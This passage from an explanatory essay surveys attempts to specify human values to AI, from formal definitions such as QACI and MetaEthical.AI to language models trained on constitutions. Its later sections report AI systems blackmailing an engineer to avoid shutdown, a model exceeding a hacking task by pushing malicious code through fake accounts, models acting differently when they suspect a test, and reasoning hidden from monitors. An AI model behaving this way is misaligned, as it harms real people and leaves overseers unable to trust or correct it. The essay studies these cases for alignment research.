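The AI system would not have to run the simulation. It could estimate what the person would conclude, perhaps by observing and questioning living people, much as people can estimate the number of primes below x with the formula x/ln x. In the example above, that formula is wrong by only about one part in 10³⁰. However, there is no theorem like the one behind that formula for predicting what a person would conclude after centuries of moral reflection.

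The recording is the non-formal ingredient. A formal definition can contain it because it is only a string of bits, but it is useful because it came from a person. The sender now has to make a model behave like that person, rather than make S refer to suffering. This is an improvement because designers can hold back part of the recording and check whether the model predicts it, whereas there is no comparable test for whether a symbol refers to suffering.

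Such a test covers only conditions like those of the recording, and a model could pass it for the wrong reason. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described one way this could happen. Suppose the laws and starting conditions of the universe take 10,000 bits to state, and the location of the recording takes another 1,000. If a separate model of the brain takes a trillion bits, the simplest account of the recording is a description of the whole universe with directions for finding the recording in it. That account fits perfectly, but it contains no separate model of the person that the designer could place in a virtual room. A similar problem arises if a more powerful agent is simulating the person, since the simplest description may then locate the recording by way of the simulator.

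*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that designers would make moral choices while appearing to make technical ones. For example, hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to be hungry may also be part of what makes people care about the hungry. The designers must also decide whose brain to use, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. A possible reply is that the modelled person could notice a bad setting and ask for a better one, or consult models of other people. This helps only if the person starts with good enough judgement and keeps it after learning that everyone else's fate depends on the answer.

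The length of the process creates another risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the person's thinking goes permanently wrong, the chance of avoiding this for 300 years is about 5 per cent. That chance rises to 97 per cent if the annual risk is 0.01 per cent. These annual risks are invented, and nobody has data on how a human mind behaves after 300 years of reflection.

Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

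### Reading values from brains

In 2019 June Ku proposed to find people's values in the workings of their brains instead of asking a simulated person. Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces MetaEthical.AI, a goal written as a computer program. The program assumes unlimited computing power, and its inputs are a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It then takes four steps:

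1. **Find how each brain decides.** The program looks for a decision algorithm, made up of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing, whose parts match the brain's causal processes. The algorithm should also summarise the person's behaviour briefly and make the person as rational as possible, a requirement that philosophers call charity.
2. **Work out what the brain's symbols mean.** The simplest ones refer to the brain's own sensory states. Others are logical and causal combinations of these, so "rain" might mean something like "whatever causes this pattern of sounds and wetness".
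3. **Improve the values by the person's own standards.** Someone may believe, for instance, that they should not hold a grudge before hearing the other side. The program simulates many ways the brain could develop and gives more weight to those that satisfy such standards.
4. **Combine the results.** A formula turns the improved values of all the brains into one ranking of outcomes.

The third step has to exclude changes that Ku calls distortions. In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader objected that "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a change is a distortion if it does not come from satisfying the person's own standards for deciding what to value. This rule is clear, but it works only if the first step has identified those standards correctly.

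Another reader found a gap in the fourth step. A ranking of outcomes does not show whether the middle outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed, and planned to rank gambles as well as outcomes. Critics can find such a gap quickly because the proposal is so explicit.

A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical.ai with questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. The commenter also doubted that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views, saying that these views depend heavily on people's surroundings and on competition for status. If that is right, two equally good simulations of the same brain could end up with different values, and how the program averages them would be a moral choice.

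Ku's program needs two things that aren't formal, an accurate causal model and the brains themselves, which someone has to pick out before the program starts. Given both, the program could find what people mean by "suffer" by tracing the connections between their brains and the world. A one-way message can only describe those connections. So Ku makes real progress on reference, but only by assuming that someone has already connected the model to the world. Ku acknowledged that the first version takes the world's basic categories as given.

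### Pointing to a file

Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), starts from a computer file, which looked easier to define than a person. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* explains that Leake's research organisation wanted a goal made entirely of mathematics because a learning system may change the concepts it uses to interpret human words.

Someone receives a file containing a question and has a set time to write a reply. The AI system's goal depends on what the reply would have been if the question had been different. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define this as follows:

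1. Consider every universe that a computer could generate, giving more weight to simpler ones.
2. Search them for the question file. Two much larger files, one made before it and one after, help to identify the right universe and time. They could include the AI system's own code and a copy of Wikipedia.
3. Find one program that separates the question file from the rest of the world, and another that puts a different file of the same length in its place.
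4. Replace the question with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", let the universe run on, and look for the reply, which carries a digital signature.
5. Treat the reply as a piece of mathematics and evaluate it. The reply can ask further questions by the same method, so a short interval can become a very long investigation.
6. Choose the action with the highest score.

Here the non-formal ingredients are the recorded file and its location in physics. A random file of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible contents, so even if a copy could turn up in 10³⁰ places, the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 10²⁷¹. Deliberate copies are a bigger problem. If the formula changes the question in a backup that nobody opens, the person answers the original question. Leake and Persson also worry that an adversary could plant copies to take control of the result, and they try to prevent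 this by making the formula favour the matches nearest in time.

QACI avoids part of the reference problem because a file, like a number, is fully defined by its structure. Any exact copy is the same file, whereas Bob and the rock are not interchangeable. But the formula still has to find the copy that a particular person is about to read. The request in step 4 is also in English, so the formula relies on that person's understanding of human values, including what "good" means.

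The choice of person therefore matters as much as it does for Christiano. A system might also have to be extremely capable before it could make useful guesses about such a goal. One reader of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* wanted to see the method solve easier problems first. A defender replied that a weaker system could still take modest actions, such as giving readable advice.

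Bostrom suggested a more desperate measure in 2014. If people cannot specify their own values in time, they could build an AI system that does what other superintelligences, perhaps created by distant civilisations, would want it to. The formal definition then has to pick out superintelligences instead of humans, and the non-formal ingredient is whatever minds exist elsewhere. Designers would also need a way to combine conflicting instructions and favour minds likely to be friendly to humans. Favouring friendly minds brings back much of the original problem, because a formula for "friendly to humans" has to refer to humans and what is good for them.

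### When the world model changes

In 2011 Peter de Blanc coined the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when a system replaces the model its designers used to define its goal. The goal refers to things in the old model that the new one may not contain.

Yudkowsky's standard example is a machine that has to make as much diamond as possible. People agree about what a diamond is, so the example avoids disputes about values. If the machine models the world as atoms, its designer can define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the machine then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and builds a better model with no objects labelled "carbon". Under the old definition, no possible future contains diamond, so every plan scores zero.

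A designer who expected this could add that carbon is whatever has six protons in its nucleus. But they would also have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it slowly decays into nitrogen. The machine might also later replace protons with quantum fields in its model of physics. Human chemists didn't have this problem when physicists discovered the nucleus, because they could examine the same stones as before and adjust their definition.

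De Blanc proposed looking for a translation between the states of the two models under which the same actions have matching effects, then using it to transfer the old scores to the new model. This works well when the new model is mostly a more detailed version of the old one, but fails if the old model is too symmetrical. Suppose the old model gives a paralysed patient two states, "in pain" and "not in pain", which look the same to the machine's sensors and alternate every hour. The new model has two patterns of brain activity that also alternate every hour. Either way of pairing the states with the patterns preserves everything the old model predicted, so the machine might work to prevent the wrong pattern.

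Sometimes one concept splits into two. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discusses how a system might extend a concept such as mass when it learns special relativity. An object has a single mass in Newton's physics, but in relativity physicists can speak of its rest mass, which stays the same, or its relativistic mass, which grows with speed and reaches twice the rest mass at about 87 per cent of the speed of light. The two are practically equal at everyday speeds, so everyday examples don't show which one a designer meant. A machine told to increase the mass in a container could add material or make the existing material move faster.

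In 2020, John Wentworth described a related difficulty that he called the pointers problem. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, including many that they never observe. A woman may want her brother in another country to be happy, not just to send cheerful letters. An AI system has to find the variable in its own model that corresponds to the brother's happiness, and there may not be one. She may also want her dead grandmother's spirit to be at peace. If there are no spirits, the system can't find what she cares about by improving its model, and someone has to decide what she would want if she knew that spirits didn't exist.

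The problem also arises outside mathematical definitions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system trained to predict what cameras will show. If it chooses actions by how good the predicted pictures look, it may tamper with the cameras. Its model could contain the fact that somebody has tampered with them, but the designers don't know how to make the system report this.

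Their report also outlines a new version of indirect normativity. Christiano had come to worry that a dangerously capable system might still be unable to reason about his 2012 definition, and that people in its strange virtual setting might reach bad conclusions. The newer version asks what real people, living in a future where their AI system protects them, would want to happen next. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, this version assumes that researchers can already train a system to answer clear questions about the consequences of its actions. It therefore depends on first solving at least part of the pointers problem.

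Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents partly answers this by giving conditions under which a new model must still contain an old concept. QACI's defenders prefer to avoid defining everyday objects. One of them argued that defining diamond in a way that holds through every change in physical theory is harder than aligning an AI system, and that a unique piece of data is easier to specify. Another commenter doubted that even mathematics is fixed, because people still disagree about its foundations. That objection seems weaker, since the dispute between classical and intuitionist mathematicians doesn't change the bits in a file.

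Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has a more general proposal called infra-Bayesian physicalism. It states goals in terms of which computations the universe runs and what their results are. A program that adds numbers is the same program whether physicists describe the machine in terms of atoms or fields, so a goal of this kind can keep its meaning when the model of physics changes. The original 2021 theory did not allow a system to prefer that fewer computations run, so the system could not treat running a mind in pain as worse than not running it. In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version without this restriction, but someone would still have to specify which computations are minds in pain.

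### Telling preferences from mistakes

A system with a good model of the world might predict exactly what a person will do and still not know what the person wants, because people make mistakes. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well.

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analysed this problem in 2018. They split a person into a reward function R, which says how much the person values each outcome, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The system sees only the behaviour p(R). Now define an anti-planner q that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that q(R) = p(−R). If q starts with the opposite of the person's real values, the two minus signs cancel:

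q(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

For example, a patient has to choose between a medicine and a poison:

| | Planner p with reward R | Anti-planner q with reward −R |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking the medicine | 10 | −10 |
| Value of taking the poison | −10 | 10 |
| How the patient chooses | takes the option with the higher value | takes the option with the lower value |
| What the patient does | takes the medicine | takes the medicine |

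Watching more choices does not help tell the two accounts apart. If the planner picks the poison by mistake one time in ten, the anti-planner also picks it one time in ten. A helper who believed the first account would make the medicine easier to get, while one who believed the second would hand over the poison.

An obvious reply is that the anti-planner is a needlessly complicated theory. But it adds only two minus signs, so a preference for short descriptions penalises it very little. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that some absurd theories are about as simple as any theory can be:

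1. Any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour also determine that behaviour. A description of the pair is therefore a description of the behaviour, apart from a fixed number of extra symbols.
2. Take a description of the behaviour, and define a reward function that gives 1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else. Add a planner that always chooses the highest reward.
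3. This pair needs only a fixed number of symbols beyond the description of the behaviour. By the first step, no other pair that fits can be shorter by more than a fixed amount.

Under the resulting theory, people never make mistakes, so the chess player wanted to lose in exactly that way, and a smoker who has tried to quit five times wanted to fail five times. The true account may be much longer because it must also specify which actions were mistakes, which can't be determined from behaviour alone.

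Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that, to infer human values, a system needs assumptions about values or rationality that it cannot derive from observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. For example, they assume that someone who screams and pulls a hand from a flame did not enjoy being burned. An alien receiver might not assume this, even if it had watched every human who ever lived.

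The result does not refute the proposals above. Christiano and Leake use behaviour only to predict what a person would answer, so they don't have to separate the person's values from mistakes, but they do have to trust that the person will correct those mistakes during the process. Ku looks inside the brain, where a planner and an anti-planner could work differently, and adds the principle of charity, an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann require.

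Kosoy's reply is to ask how good a person is at achieving each possible goal. In simplified form, her measure gives a goal U the score

log₂(1/P(U)) − K(U)

P(U) is the probability that a randomly chosen program would achieve U at least as well as the person does, and K(U) is the number of bits it takes to describe U. A goal scores well if the person achieves it far better than chance and it is also simple. With invented figures for a strong chess player, the scores might be:

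| Possible goal | Skill, log₂(1/P) | Length, K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| To lose | about 0 | 100 | about −100 |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The second goal scores badly because almost any program would lose as often as she does. The third explains her moves perfectly, but describing it takes as many bits as describing the moves. Kosoy's measure therefore rules out both the anti-planner and the theory that people never make mistakes.

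The measure relies on the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This is reasonable for a strong chess player, but less so for a smoker, who may be much better at finding cigarettes than at giving them up. The measure could indicate that the smoker wants to smoke. A system that also asked the smoker would do better, although it would have to decide how much weight to give to words that contradict actions.

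Small-scale research on such formal definitions continued in 2025 and 2026, mainly on the underlying theory, including work by Ogren and by Wentworth and Lorell. None of the proposals is close to use. Ku wrote code for an infinitely powerful computer, so it is hard even to test, and QACI requires estimates about every universe a computer could generate. AI systems can now do much of the mathematics such a project would need, but people would still have to judge whether a definition had picked out the right person and interpreted them correctly.

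## Ordinary language and models trained on human text

The companies that build today's AI systems use none of these definitions. They train a language model to predict large amounts of human text, train it again on feedback about its answers, and describe in ordinary prose how they want it to behave. Ahmed and colleagues worry that relying on people's preferences can reduce a complicated idea with a cultural history to a binary choice. Still, a model trained this way can discuss at length what makes an act cruel, which no receiver could learn from Lincos.

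### How alien these systems are

Models trained on human text clearly share our language but lack our bodies. Many can also take in images. The research on convergence suggests that they share our broad categories but not always the finer distinctions within them. Their motives are much harder to judge.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values the company wants its model Claude to have. In the preface, Anthropic says it uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text went into its training. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, reads the same document as an attempt to educate a mind unlike ours.

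One set of experiments gives some support to both views. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4 did this because its safety training had not prepared it for such situations, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

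If that explanation is right, the bad behaviour came from human writers. But few people become more willing to sabotage medical research because someone calls them by a different name. This evidence suggests that the models are alien mainly in how their motives work, and much less in the ideas they can express.

### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus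 has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

The octopus story makes the same point as Harnad's Chinese dictionary, but it also predicts that a system trained only on text would fail at practical tasks such as giving advice about bears. Current language models can easily give such advice. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a model has learned from millions, many of whom describe bears, sticks and what happens when someone uses a stick against a bear. Many models also learn from images, so an argument about text alone doesn't apply to them.

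A language model's advice may be useful without being meaningful. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) agrees with Bender and Koller and calls the output of a model like ChatGPT "literally meaningless". He thinks the output looks impressive only because human readers project meaning onto it.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen have replied that a model's words may inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. They draw on Saul Kripke, who pointed out that many people believe only one thing about Peano, that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic. This belief is false, because Dedekind discovered them first. These people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others, who got it from others, back to people who knew him. In the same way, the octopus overheard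 sentences about real bears, not just patterns of pulses.

If this is right, a model's word "suffer" has an advantage over the S in a formal message, because its history connects it to creatures in pain. The weak point is Kripke's condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Whether a language model has such intentions is as disputed as whether its words refer.

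Inherited reference would also not be enough to specify values. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. A machine told to protect elms would have to tell them from beeches. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and models, including GPT-4, rated about 4,400 words. The ratings agreed well on features such as emotional tone, less well on sensory features, and least on features tied to moving a body. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual features.

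A model can probably apply the word "suffer" to a grieving parent or someone with a burned hand as well as the people it learned from can. But those people disagree about whether insects suffer, and the history of the word does not show which of them is right.

### LaCroix's case for language

LaCroix argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, whether the other party is a person or a machine. His main argument has three steps:

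1. Giving a task to an AI system is a case of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it.
2. Such problems come from unequal information. If a principal knew everything the agent knew, it could write a contract that made the agent do exactly what it wanted, even if their goals conflicted. Shared goals are not enough without information, either. If one player picks a number and both win only if the other guesses it, they can want the same thing and still lose.
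3. Language is uniquely good at transferring information, because speakers can combine words to describe a goal in as much detail as they like.

LaCroix also argues from the history of AI. Early systems failed because programmers had to write a rule for every situation. Machine learning made behaviour flexible but left the objective fixed, and he expects objectives to need the same flexibility. Asking people what they want is faster than inferring it from their behaviour, and many different goals can fit the same behaviour.

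The second step works only if the principal can enforce the contract. An employer can withhold wages, but a person may have no similar way to enforce a contract with a very capable AI system. In that case, conflicting goals matter however much each side knows. An agent with conflicting goals can also lie, so a shared language does not guarantee that the principal receives accurate information.

The third step is not enough to support LaCroix's conclusion. He credits language with letting speakers combine parts into larger wholes and nest those wholes inside others. The sender's formula ∀x (Sx → Px) has both features. English also has a very large number of speakers who already use its words for the same things. LaCroix does write that language relies on shared meanings, but combining symbols does not create those meanings.

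*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes formal languages from the 1990s that let programs exchange beliefs, commitments and requests. These languages had exact, logic-based meanings, but they depended on hand-built catalogues of concepts and were often too rigid for open-ended use. The paper also examines 18 newer protocols for AI agents and finds that most deliver messages reliably but do little to help the agents check what was meant. A protocol can transmit "Book a flight to Springfield" perfectly without settling whether the traveller is going to Illinois or Massachusetts, which a human travel agent would ask.

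All this supports LaCroix's weaker fallback claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values. The stronger claim is difficult to test because LaCroix allows that simple signals can align simple values, and he draws no sharp line between simple and robust values. A guide dog that serves its owner well in busy streets without a language may therefore not be a counterexample. He also thought in 2024 that language models gave no grounds for optimism, but he accepted that a merely functional understanding of language could be enough. Models that carry out long software projects from written instructions now have a good deal of that functional understanding.

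### Principles in prose

Developers can write instructions for a model in any notation, but they mostly write prose. Rozenshtein puts the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 at more than 20,000 words. It ranks whom Claude should listen to: Anthropic, then businesses that build products on Claude, then users of those products. An earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails and left less room for judgement about the situation, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The January version, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), lists several Claude models among its authors, whereas no designer of an interstellar message has been able to ask the receiver for comments on a draft.

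OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. OpenAI also ranks instructions by their source, in what it calls a chain of command, and asks models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. It illustrates many of the principles with sample replies marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Freudenthal's actors used "Ben" and "Mal" in much the same way, but OpenAI's readers already understand the surrounding sentences.

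Prose that everyone can read may still give conflicting guidance. In October 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues published a test of documents that set out values in ordinary language. With the help of a language model, they wrote more than 300,000 requests, each forcing a choice between two legitimate values, such as a company's profits and fairness to poorer customers. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' answers differed significantly on more than 70,000 of them.

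Much of that disagreement is weak evidence about the documents, because the companies trained their models differently, but two other results are stronger evidence. Requests that divided OpenAI's own models were 5 to 13 times as likely as other requests to lead all of them to break the Model Spec, which suggests that the text gave poor guidance there. For example, a model that assumes the best about a user's intentions may have to break a rule about avoiding harm. Zhang and colleagues also gave three leading models the same text of the Model Spec and had them judge whether the same answers complied with it. The three agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

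In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed inventing new words rather than writing longer documents. The words would name human concepts that models lack and model concepts that people lack. To teach a model a new word, they adjust only the numbers that represent it, until prompts containing the word produce answers like those in a set of examples. They made one word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes answers more varied.

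In a follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words. One model described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers could check an explanation by putting it in a prompt in place of the word. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, terms that look unrelated to a human reader but have the same effect on a model. So a person and a model can agree on what a word does and still connect it to different things. A word for short answers is easy to check because anyone can count the sentences, but to teach a word for kindness, someone would first have to choose examples of kindness.

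### Knowing what was meant

A system clever enough to be dangerous would probably know that the son in Yudkowsky's story of the burning building wanted his mother alive. But it would act on that knowledge only if its own goals led it to.

The instruction "do what I mean" does not solve this, because it works only on a system that already cares about following instructions as people intend them. Designers have to build in that concern while the system is still too simple to explain what they should build. If they get it slightly wrong, a more capable successor may fully understand the mistake and still have no reason to correct it.

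This argument fits best where programmers write down a goal before the machine understands people. Language models partly reverse that order. A model learns what "blackmail" means from human text before anyone trains it to avoid blackmail, so its developers do not have to define the word. They still have to connect what the model has learned to what it does. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, a model wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and then argued that its assigned mission came first.

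A more serious case occurred outside fiction in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

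In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

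When somebody asked, the model could correctly answer whether people were real, but while pursuing the task it reached a wrong answer that suited the task, as people also do. One could see this as a factual mistake, since a model that believes nobody is real sees no one to protect. Still, someone who had fully taken on the value would examine such a convenient conclusion more closely before acting on it.

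These cases do not show how models usually behave. Researchers designed the blackmail scenarios to tempt models, and AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skills without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

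### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of training made Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to choose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also explaining its values | about 3% |
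| About 85 million tokens with explanations | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The first two kinds of training data show the same choice, so most of the difference seems to come from the reasons. The result for the advice data in the last row is more surprising. In that data a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it through, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act. Yet the advice worked as well as 28 times as much text that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

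Claude wrote the advice, then revised each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that last revision, the rate rose to 19 per cent. The model therefore received Claude's interpretation of the values in Anthropic's text. Ahmed and colleagues warn that replacing human annotators with data and judgements from models may leave people with fewer ways to contest those values.

In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later training by reward. Models that remembered the constitution better tended to behave better, which suggests they had done more than memorise it.

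However, the models gave different answers to "what do you think?" and "what does Claude think?". The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model. Similarly, a historian who can recite a Roman priest's duties without feeling bound by them would give different answers when asked what they think and what the priest thinks. Kutasov and colleagues take the difference between the models' answers as a sign that the model has not fully taken on the character its training describes.

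They also found that training on near copies of a test can improve behavior on that test and little else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never chose blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Newer models still have this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Training on explanations seems to generalize better than training on examples alone, but the experiments used older models and a few kinds of temptation. They cannot show that a value will hold in situations nobody thought to test.

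### Models that suspect a test

Developers judge whether a model has absorbed its values mostly by its behaviour in invented situations. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that has adopted a value and a model that only knows what its examiners want to see would both behave well in a test they recognised.

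A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model without the right values misbehaves half the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If such a model never suspected a test, each pass would halve the odds that the model being tested lacked the right values. If it suspects 96 per cent of tests, it passes 98 per cent of them, and halving those odds takes about 34 passes.

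That is close to the worst case, because a model can suspect that it is in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. There is some evidence that recent models behave differently when they suspect a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a programming environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

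Anthropic has looked inside its models for the same effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse. Either way, the constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so a model that changes its behaviour has not fully absorbed at least that principle.

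The uncertainty already affects how people interpret improvements. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators re-ran the hacking incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model has written that it thinks the situation is simulated.

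Investigators can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In the terms of goal-oriented communication, the developers' sensing is becoming less safe, because they may get no warning when a model has failed to acquire a value.

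A remaining option is to translate a model's internal states into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The method revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these cases by other means.

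However, the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not descriptions that are true in ordinary English, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code in which familiar words stand for something else. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. Those checks are needed because a successful reconstruction shows only that one copy can decode the other's descriptions.
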